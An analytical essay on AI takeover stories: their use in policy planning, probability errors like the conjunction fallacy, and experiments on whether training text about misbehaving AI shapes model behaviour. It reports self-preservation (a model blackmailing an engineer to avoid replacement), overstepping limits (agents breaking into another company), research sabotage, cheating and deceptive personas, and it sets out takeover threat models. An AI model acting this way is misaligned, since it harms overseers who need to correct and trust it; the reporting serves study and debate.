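Some writers use a takeover story to work out what a government should do, and a story used this way doesn't have to be the most likely one. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a threat, write a plausible scenario, list ways to detect and respond to it, and look for gaps. They begin with five assumptions, including that AI could speed up its own development and that developers may be unable to control an AI's goals. They argue that if even some of these are true, there are risks worth preparing for. This is reasonable general advice, but their story of lost control needs several of the assumptions to be true at once.

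In the story, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. The safety team asks for a pause, but the managers refuse because a less careful competitor might catch up. Soon the staff can't follow most of the experiments, and the model has designed many of its own safeguards. It wins the managers' trust with a series of discoveries and asks for more computing power. Eventually it attempts a takeover, perhaps with new weapons that the government felt forced to deploy. Wasil and colleagues call this particular version quite unlikely.

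Wasil and colleagues draw their proposals almost entirely from the earlier part of the story. Some employees in the story are worried but don't know whom in the government to tell, so Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline with trained staff and regular interviews at the leading companies. The managers control all the information, so they also recommend that the government place inspectors inside the companies. In the first 48 hours after a warning, they want officials to halt work on the model, secure the files that contain it and call in experts. They say little about fighting an AI that has already won, and they think the best time to act is before the rapid growth begins. Readers who find the story's weapons absurd can still see why a hotline would be useful.

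The worried employees in takeover scenarios now have real counterparts. Conitzer recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned in a widely read post that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

A single story can lead planners to prepare for only one disaster. *The future of AI*, by the think tank CFG, therefore offers five scenarios, ranging from a slump in AI to an explosion of machine intelligence. Officials can consider how a policy would work in each. A hotline for AI workers would cost little in a slump and might be valuable in an explosion, while a fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI would matter most in futures where AI spreads quickly through the economy.

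The AI Futures Project has since used a scenario to argue for a policy. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this story, the United States and China act together to delay the arrival of AI far beyond human ability from 2030 to 2040. The writers worked backwards from the outcome they wanted, but the critics' job is the same as before. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. The vignette workshops invited this kind of complaint, and to answer it the writers would have to show why each leader would find it worthwhile to cooperate.

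Researchers can also classify fictional AI failures alongside real accidents. Scott and Yampolskiy label each failure by the kind of harm it does, how deliberate it was, how hard it would have been to prevent, and the stage at which the fault entered, from the original concept to decommissioning. They apply the same labels to a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray, a chatbot that learned racist language from its users, and *Terminator*.

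Their labels trace the faults in *Colossus* partly to the concept, the stage when somebody should have asked whether to build the machine at all. They give the same label to real software that censors social media in China, as its owners want it to. Both machines carry out their task, and better testing would not have removed the problem, because the fault lies in the decision to build them. For *Her*, a film in which virtual assistants form intimate relationships with many people, they instead record an accidental design failure that causes emotional harm.

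Such labels depend heavily on who applies them, as Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge for preventability and intent. Their entry for the film of *Colossus* lists mental, emotional, social and cultural harm but no physical harm, although a missile destroys a town. Counting real and imagined cases together would also be a mistake, because the number of films about killer robots depends on what audiences will pay to see. The catalogue is more useful for finding a real failure that resembles a fictional one. An engineer who doubts that anyone would build Colossus can look up other systems that were flawed in concept and see who approved them and why.

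## What a story can prove and how it misleads

A takeover scenario can be unlikely even if its critics find no implausible step in it. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step believable may wrongly conclude that the whole story is probable.

The same arithmetic can make almost anything look impossible. If a critic splits each of the ten steps in two and again gives every step 80%, the answer drops to about 1%, though the events haven't changed. To keep it at 11%, he would have to give each smaller step about 89%, and people are often reluctant to go that high. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. Critics also tend to forget that each step's probability should assume all the earlier steps have happened. An AI that has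 already deceived its makers and copied itself out of their building is much more likely to resist being switched off than an AI picked at random.

The 11% is also only the chance of that one story, and a takeover could happen in other ways. If there are twenty independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way when they concede a detail of Sable's plan but reply that a cleverer machine would have found another way.

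But the routes in takeover stories are rarely independent. Most of them need an AI whose aims conflict with what people want, so the chance that at least one of those routes happens can't be higher than the chance that such an AI ever exists. In the table, each of the twenty routes has a 2% chance overall, and the only thing that changes is how much of the uncertainty lies in the shared premise.

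| Chance that the premise is true | Chance of each route if it is true | Chance of at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 33% |
| 50% | 4% | 28% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 20% | Just under 10% |

*AI Agents Have Contextual Utility Functions* sets out the usual argument for a takeover as a chain of this kind. An AI becomes far more intelligent than people. It maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and the scores don't quite match human values. People eventually get in its way, so it plans to become independent of them and impossible to stop. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that such an AI would maximise a score can't give the whole argument more than a 30% chance of being right, however the story ends. This limit doesn't apply to stories without that premise, such as Forster's, in which the Machine has no aims.

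People can also go wrong by treating linked events as independent. One forum writer estimated the chances that a future AI civilisation would have each of six qualities, among them consciousness, concern for others and a capacity for boredom. He multiplied these to get a 46% chance that it would have all six, and multiplied the chances of lacking each to get about a 0.00004% chance that it would have none. A reader asked whether this required the six to be independent. It does, and they probably aren't, because the same training would shape all of them. If there were a 10% chance of a flaw that removed all six, the chance of having none would be at least 10%, which is 250,000 times his figure.

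### Why detail makes a story convincing

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more likely, because every future that fits the longer version also fits the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge the more detailed prediction to be more likely, and named this error the conjunction fallacy. They questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The first group's average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

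Students made the same mistake about disasters. They put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, but the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. Someone who thinks a Soviet invasion of Poland would very probably end diplomatic relations lets that high probability influence their answer and doesn't allow enough for the small chance of an invasion.

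Adding a motive has much the same effect. Students read about Mr P., a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked what the investigation might conclude. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the possibility included a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police. He could have killed the employee for other reasons, so the version with a motive is less likely. A scenario writer who explains why an AI wants more computers likewise makes the story easier to believe but less likely, because the explanation rules out every version in which the AI wants them for something else.

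The forecasters have a fair defence. None of them saw both questions, so nobody contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a real danger that the other had overlooked, in which case the mistake was the other group's low estimate for the suspension alone. A good scenario can also alert a reader to a danger he had overlooked. If he had never considered that a hospital might lose the ability to schedule its own operations, he has learned of a possible route to dependence and may reasonably become more worried. But he should raise his estimate for dependence in general, and keep it above his estimate for that particular story. The defence doesn't cover every experiment. In some, Tversky and Kahneman put the longer and shorter versions on one list, and most people still ranked the longer one as more likely.

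Tversky and Kahneman think a scenario can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. They object to using one as the main tool for judging how likely something is, partly because a plan that succeeds makes a better story than a plan that fails. A careful plan succeeds through one chain of fairly likely steps, but it can fail in many ways, each unlikely by itself, and no writer can describe them all. Takeover stories often follow an AI's successful plan, so a reader sees every step that works and few of the events that might have stopped it, such as an accountant becoming suspicious or a power cut.

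People make this error much less often when they count cases instead of judging percentages. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine 1,000 possible futures, estimate how many contain an AI takeover, and then estimate how many of those begin with a race between an American company and a Chinese one. The second estimate can't be larger than the first.

Merely picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that the effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. They asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students given familiar symptoms,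 such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to picture vaguer symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Both experiments measured opinions just after a short exercise, so they can't show how a novel affects its readers' beliefs over a year.

### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky warned about stories of this kind in his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He had noticed that discussions of AI often began with *Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as they later did for many of the students in Budapest. People who do this treat a film as something that has happened once and might happen again, but a few people made up the events of *Terminator* and chose what would entertain an audience.

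The film influences even people who disagree with it. Someone who says the future won't be exactly like *Terminator* is still starting from the film, and will probably change only a few details, perhaps by making the robots less violent. He may never consider a future without robots. Yudkowsky also argued that even a careful science fiction writer can't do a forecaster's job, because a story can't express probabilities. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several weapons that might work against an alien, but a writer has to choose one for the hero to carry into the spaceship.

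The warning applies equally to the takeover story that Yudkowsky later wrote with Soares. They offer Sable as an illustration. Readers can check how much it swayed them by leaving it out and asking whether the book's argument is still as convincing. If it isn't, the story persuaded them more than an illustration should.

A story can refute a general claim, because one possible counterexample is enough. Suppose a designer says that a machine that always asks for consent can't take anything from people against their real wishes. In Iceman's novella, the machine, CelestAI, asks everyone and still gets what it wants by manipulating their answers. The events only have to be possible, not likely, to show that the designer's rule is no guarantee. Williamson's story similarly refutes the idea that a machine is safe if it sincerely protects people from harm. Neither story is evidence that anyone will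 build such a machine, or that present methods would produce one.

Some critics go further and say that the whole fear of AI takeover comes from fiction. One forum member argued that many people on LessWrong had learned to worry from fan fiction, including Iceman's, and that their arguments still followed the plots. Someone who does worry about AI replied that he had avoided reading the best-known of these stories. Neither had counted how many people got their worry from fiction. The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true, since a person can first hear of a real danger in a novel. But he should be less confident in the belief if he has never seen an argument for it that stands up without the plot.

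### Iceman's objection to his own story

One of the strongest arguments against treating CelestAI as a forecast came from Iceman, who wrote the novella. In November 2023, on its eleventh anniversary, he reminded readers in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* that it was speculative fiction and a product of its time. When he wrote it, people expected AI to think in symbols and maximise a utility function. They expected somebody to write a "seed AI" that repeatedly improved its own source code. Because human values are complicated, they thought the programmers would probably misspecify its objective, as Hanna did with the ponies.

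Developers instead train language models with gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the model's numbers. Iceman sees no reason to expect this procedure to produce an "inner homunculus", a little agent hidden inside the model with its own plans.

For the technical case, he recommends Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky compares training an AI with evolution. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people use contraception, so a process that selects for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. Pope answers that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them value it and instead gave them rewards such as the pleasure of sex. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text about what people want and why, so its training can build on concepts it already has.

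*Alignment Is Proven Tractable* (2026) adds evidence from everyday use. Ten years earlier, nobody knew how to convey to a computer what they meant, and much of the theory of AI risk assumed that nobody would find out. Today's models usually infer which of several meanings a person intends, and ask when they can't tell. In one example, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to live on, and the model suggests asking the child's parents. Leinster's Joe would have looked up what happened to the dog and told the child. The essay calls the problem tractable rather than solved.

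*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, an imaginary debate between an optimist and a pessimist, offers another argument for Iceman's side. The optimist calls language models "a statistical mirror of human common sense". When a model stops imitating people well, for instance by repeating one phrase over and over, it also stops being useful. If this holds generally, a model that drifted away from human ways of thinking would become incompetent before it became dangerous. The pessimist thinks the same fault illustrates why alignment is hard. A model can look sensible until it meets a situation its training didn't cover, and nobody can be sure beforehand what it will do there.

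The main reply to Iceman is that understanding a value is different from acting on it. Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is given the goal of making people happy and does so by interfering with their brains. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he wrote, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." It would go ahead anyway, because its goal would be the one in its code, not the one its programmers had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the point to language models in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A model can imitate a friendly person without being friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. Con artists are a human example, since they often understand their victims very well.

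The reply is correct, but the good news still matters. Today's models understand a great deal while people can still retrain them or switch them off. In the older picture, an AI would understand people properly only once it was too powerful to correct. Developers can use that understanding now, for example by having one model judge whether another has followed the spirit of a request. Sledge had no such help when he wrote the Prime Directive. It is still difficult to make a model act on what it understands in situations nobody has tested and when it could gain by doing something else.

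That difficulty may grow as companies change how they train AI. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that an AI can do impressive things by imitating people or by searching for whatever actions achieve an objective. A system that searches will use any means that work, unless something stops it. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* traces much of the disagreement to a prediction about future systems. It says people find approval rewarding in itself, which keeps them from pursuing their goals ruthlessly. Optimists expect powerful AI to have something similar, as today's models seem to, while pessimists expect it not to, and hardly anyone on either side still relies on CelestAI to make their case.

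### What the agents of 2026 have changed

A reader of *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* saw no sign in the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 that the added intelligence served any goal; it only made the models better at predicting the next word. In this reader's view, the models had no goals and needed none, because their training didn't require them to be agents. That is still a reasonable description of pretraining, but companies now also use reinforcement learning to train models to finish long tasks, then give them tools and let them work alone. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody can reassure people by saying that language models only produce text.

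The break-in doesn't refute Iceman's doubts about an inner homunculus. If METR is right, the agents broke in because of their task, whereas CelestAI has one permanent goal for the whole universe. But even if Iceman is right, an agent that breaks rules to do well in a test can cause serious damage without such a goal.

In *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, iceman writes that deep learning doesn't look as if it will "FOOM", forum slang for an AI quickly making itself vastly more intelligent. He also writes that gradient descent doesn't look as if it will lead to a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. One commenter replies that he checked the prediction too early, because a sudden leap could come only after AI systems could develop their own code without close help from a skilled programmer, which they couldn't do at the time.

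AI systems are now much closer to improving themselves, and it is out of date to say they play no part in it. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, though the company had used its own models to make the ratings. The improvement still takes months, many people and a lot of hardware, which is very unlike a seed AI that rewrites itself overnight. People who expect a treacherous turn and people who don't both predict that a weak system will behave well, so only tests that look for hidden aims can distinguish between the two views.

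Iceman would also like to see AI risk shown through working demonstrations, which no story can provide. He says computer security experts expect anyone who claims to have found a flaw to demonstrate it with a working attack. Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, worries few people because the demonstrations are slow and difficult. Meltdown, a weakness in processors, came with a program that read passwords out of a password manager, and he thinks Intel took it seriously because of such demonstrations.

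Other forum members objected that the lack of a demonstration doesn't make a system safe. One pointed out that cryptographers were already holding a conference in 2006 on how to protect secrets from quantum computers, when the best demonstration of one had factored 15 into 3 times 5. The cryptographers had a sound mathematical reason to expect more. A complete demonstration of an AI takeover would itself be a takeover, but people can reasonably ask for demonstrations of the separate steps, and some of these now exist. The blackmail experiments produced threats against an invented engineer, and the July agents actually broke into another company. Nobody has demonstrated an AI that holds power against its owners' efforts to remove it, which is the step the stories most depend on.

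### Whether critics owe a rival story

When critics attack one part of a scenario, Kokotajlo has sometimes asked them to write their own. His defenders think he has earned the right to ask. In an online discussion, one compared him to someone who redecorates a shabby shared room after others have neglected it for years. If they then complain about the colour, he can fairly invite them to paint a wall. Another participant said that if the new decorations include a plant that gives someone an allergic reaction, "you should have done it yourself" is a bad answer. A third worried that people who expect to be asked to write a scenario will stay away, including some whose criticism would have been useful.

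A critic who finds a wrong figure in a takeover story, or shows that a step is impossible, doesn't need to offer an alternative history. But if the critic says that nothing dramatic will happen, that is also a forecast, and it is fair to ask for dates and details.

Even then, a single rival story is a poor test. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no takeover happens, spread evenly over 1,000 different histories, and a 10% chance that one does, spread evenly over 20. Each peaceful history then has a 0.09% chance and each takeover history a 0.5% chance, so the most likely single story is a takeover even though a takeover is unlikely overall. A critic who had to choose one peaceful history would be choosing a less likely story than any of the takeovers, even if he were right about the outcome. He would do better to give probabilities for a few events that both sides agree to check, such as whether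 companies will still employ human programmers at the end of 2028.

### Dangers without a villain

A scheming AI is convenient for a writer because it gives the story one opponent with a plan and a moment when the characters discover it. Critics object that it also hides dangers that have no such opponent, including slow changes and harm that people deliberately cause with obedient AI. If Sherman's finding about the invented disease carries over, a gradual loss of human influence will seem less likely than an attack simply because it is harder to picture.

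*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* argues that the real danger lies in the years before AI surpasses people, when some people may use narrower systems to concentrate power and destroy others. It also predicts confidently that AI trained on human writing will keep human values as it grows more capable. The replies to Iceman give good reason to doubt that prediction, but the warning about people doesn't depend on it. If anything, more successful alignment makes the warning more serious, since a dictator would have most use for a machine that reliably obeys.

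A government that prepared only for a scheming machine would test models for deception and guard the computers they run on. Neither measure would stop a president from using an obedient model to replace everyone who might disobey him, or help people whose wages fall because AI does their work more cheaply.

Not all the fiction deserves the charge. Nobody plots anything in "The Machine Stops", and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* leaves a few people with enormous power over everyone else. Experimental evidence also weighs against the stronger claim that talk of catastrophe distracts the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about them, but no less concerned about present harms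 such as bias and misinformation. The participants read news headlines, not novels, though, and the experiments measured their survey answers. Officials with limited time and money may still have to neglect one danger when they work on another.

### Effects on the public and on governments

Showing that fiction changes opinion is much harder outside an experiment. The British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal is often cited as evidence. About a quarter of its respondents described robots when asked to explain AI, but the survey didn't trace where they got the idea, which could have come from newspapers as easily as from films. Familiarity with a fear also doesn't predict how much it worries people. Obsolescence and alienation concerned equal numbers of respondents, though far more had come across the idea of obsolescence.

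The best-known case of influence on a government is *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager connects his home computer to an American military machine, mistakes its simulation of nuclear war for a game, and nearly starts a real one. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016). Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983, the weekend it came out. A few days later, in a meeting about nuclear weapons, he described the plot and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the President thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

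This is unusually good evidence because the question has a date and led to an inquiry, but it doesn't show that the directive depended on the film. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could get into computers on a network, and the screenwriters had consulted him. The film brought his old argument to a man with the power to act on it. The government also took only part of the plot seriously, since the directive dealt with break-ins like the teenager's but not with the machine that runs its war game with real missiles.

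The evidence for *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is weaker. Reagan saw it in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Admirers of the film link it to the treaty he signed with the Soviet Union in 1987, but that was four years later and with a different Soviet leader. About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast, and surveys before and after it found little change in their opinions on nuclear weapons. Still, accounts that these two films changed Reagan's mind helped inspire the project that produced *A Friendly Face*.

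The one clear statement from a senior official about *AI 2027* came in May 2025, when Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. This shows that the scenario reached the White House within weeks, which few think-tank papers do, but not that it changed a decision. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In the scenario's race ending, the same fear leads a committee to keep using a suspect AI, so a reader can take the story as a warning against racing or as a reminder that there is a race to win.

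## What happens when AI models are trained on these stories

Takeover stories may also influence the machines they describe. Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes the stories, summaries of their plots and long arguments about them. In Gwern's story, a model reads about the evil AI Clippy and begins to act like it. In March 2025, Alexander Turner, who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking, raised a less dramatic version of this as a real possibility. Writing as TurnTrout (2025) in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, he proposed the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI systems behaving badly.

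### How a description could become behaviour

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and a chat assistant works by continuing a text in which an AI answers a user. Suppose the training text included 100 passages in which an AI learns that its owners plan to switch it off, and the AI resisted in 70 of them. A model that predicts such passages well would give resistance about a 70% chance. If someone then tells the model that it is an AI and shows it an email about its own replacement, it may resist for the same reason, even though its words now go to a real mailbox instead of a story.

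What a model writes also depends on how the text opens, since a help-desk log and a thriller have different likely continuations. Post-training changes these tendencies but can cover only some situations, so much of the dispute is about what a model does in the others.

A model can also learn a behaviour from plain statements that describe it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

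Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that models often misbehave in the ways that people writing about AI risk had predicted. The writers may have been right, researchers may find only the faults they look for, or the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour. Anthropic reported one likely case of the third. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's research, probably because transcripts from that research were in its training text. The transcripts recorded an experiment, so if they caused the behaviour, it didn't depend on fiction.

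### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four models whose pretraining text contained different material about AI. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens of text and had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the models companies sell.

- The baseline model learned from ordinary web text, with whatever people happen to write about AI.
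- For the filtered model, the researchers removed most text about AI and replaced it with repeats of other text.
- A third model learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems facing a difficult choice do the wrong thing. These made up about 1% of the total.
- A fourth learned from the ordinary text plus a similar amount of invented documents in which the AI systems do the right thing.

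The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action that would help an AI keep its goals, gain power or avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from existing texts about AI safety. One question comes from the part of *AI 2027* in which an AI designs its successor. The model must choose between a successor that follows the developers' specification and one that secretly preserves the model's values.

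Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays, podcasts and *AI 2027*, and the invented documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook. The researchers wrote no documents for those, so they could check whether the models had learned anything more general. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. For the last two columns, all four models had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

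| Pretraining text | Articles | Textbook | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. The researchers had written nearly 3,000 of them for each article question, so a low score on those questions could simply mean that the model remembered the recommended choice. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence, although those questions also cover familiar topics such as deception and power.

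The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model guessing at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the 51% doesn't show a settled preference for it. On the textbook questions, the bad examples made no difference. They had a much larger effect when the researchers used them only late in training. The model chose the harmful action on 67% of the article questions when the bad examples appeared only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining, and on 74% when they appeared only in a short extra stage after pretraining.

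After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining unexpectedly now did better than the baseline, with 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, so post-training can suppress it more easily. But the models that saw bad examples only late in pretraining stayed worse than the baseline, at 42% and 43%. Nobody has explained why the timing reverses the result, so a company would be rash to add stories about evil AI in the hope of improving its model.

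The post-training was also simpler than what large companies use. It left out reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly dealt with users who ask for dangerous or offensive material. Two Olmo models of similar size, from another developer, chose the harmful action on 8% and 13% of the article questions, so good examples in pretraining are not the only way to get a low rate.

The good examples also didn't protect the model against damage from later training. Training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and all four became misaligned. After training on the financial advice, the good-examples model recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as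 ruler of the world.

Each of these models cost about $35,000 to train, so the researchers trained only one for each kind of text and can't say how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. The models were also too weak to use tools or carry out a long task. The researchers tested whether they chose the harmful one of two written answers, which doesn't show whether a model would take a harmful action such as blackmailing an engineer.

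### Whether fiction works as well as plain examples

The good examples in the main experiment included research papers, news reports, science fiction passages and film plots. Most described directly what an AI did in a dangerous situation and why. Tice and colleagues also tried longer stories. For one set, they had old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a steadfast artificial companion for Huckleberry Finn. Another set contained nearly 29,000 new stories about a virtuous being with an invented name.

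Both sets worked much less well than the direct examples. Most of a long story is about scenery and other characters, and an AI that keeps someone company on a raft seldom has to decide whether to deceive its makers. The researchers also suspect that models this small can't easily apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous choice.

Anthropic had better results with larger models. Its researchers wanted to know why Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced, and how to prevent such behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considers three explanations. Training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, the model might have picked up a bad habit while learning other skills, or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers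 came to favour the last explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the blackmail test the model worked by itself.

In a related test, the model had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Post-training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, so the model plays other AI characters more like those in its pretraining text.

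The researchers therefore tried to change how the model predicted AI characters in general would behave. They generated 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories about AI systems that act according to Claude's constitution, the document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but training on them significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. Training on a larger collection of stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

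Some of the stories showed an AI character keeping its self-criticism under control or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail was necessary or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked as well.

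Other experiments suggest that explaining why an assistant behaves well matters more than showing it behave well. The researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant passes up a chance to misbehave, in situations much like the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests.

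If reasons matter most, fiction has an advantage over a list of correct actions because a narrator can say what a character is thinking. Anthropic deliberately used this advantage in its training stories, whereas the kind companion on Huckleberry Finn's raft usually had no hard decision to explain.

### Whether evil-AI stories caused the blackmail

The press simplified this research. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, wrote that Anthropic had traced the behaviour to fictional stories online. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), gave the same impression. But in a statement that both articles quote, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That could include news reports, forum posts and safety research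 as well as novels.

In its technical account, Anthropic says that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AI characters from science fiction stories, but this is a guess. The experiments support a different claim, that changing those expectations changes the model's behaviour. Stories about good AI could reduce blackmail even if stories about bad AI had never caused any.

Tice and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because their filter removed far more than fiction. It deleted any document that contained the name of a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, the name of an AI company or a technical term such as "large language model". It also deleted documents that mentioned a robot or an AI together with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". In total it removed more than 9% of the pretraining text, including a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI.

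To test the press claim that fiction leads models to blackmail, researchers would have to remove one kind of text at a time from the training data and replace it with the same amount of unrelated text. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model trained on all the text blackmails in 60 of 100 runs. If that fell to 55 without the fiction but to 30 without the news and safety research, then the news and research would have contributed more to the blackmail than the fiction did.

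A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article rejects the whole explanation, arguing that AI systems behave badly in novels for the same reason they would in reality. Gaining power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Some of the blackmail transcripts fit this account. In an excerpt that Kutasov and colleagues publish, the model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests, that it can't do so once the company has shut it down, and that it should therefore use the affair as leverage. But a model continuing a thriller might write the same speech for its villain, so the transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Both could also be true, since the model could have taken the character from fiction, and the character's goal could have given it a reason to blackmail.

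Research on cheating shows that text can affect a model's behaviour even when it contains no villain. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in training could become misaligned in other ways. Standard safety training made the models behave in chats, but they still misbehaved when carrying out tasks. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the link between cheating and bad character. Apparently, what a model has learned from text about the kind of AI that cheats affects whether its misbehaviour spreads beyond cheating.

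### How a model judges fictional machines

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used fiction to test models instead of training them. A language model recalled the important decisions that robots and AI systems make in 824 works, mostly films, television series and novels but also 95 scientific books. It then turned these decisions into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. In one question, a spacecraft computer that has already killed one crew member must decide whether to let another back in.

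The main scores come from a much smaller set. Three people labelled 264 answers to 51 questions as desirable or undesirable, and the researchers scored the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The machines' decisions in the original works matched human judgement 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched it 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when the researchers also gave it a good set of written rules. Asimov's Three Laws were one set of rules that reached this score, after a single round of automatic revision.

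The comparison makes the rules look somewhat better than they are. With them, Gemini only had to say whether an answer broke a rule, which is usually easier than judging whether the answer was desirable, as it had to do without them. The questions also don't reliably reflect the works, because they come from a model's memory. In the question about Skynet, the computer in *Terminator*, it attacks to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself.

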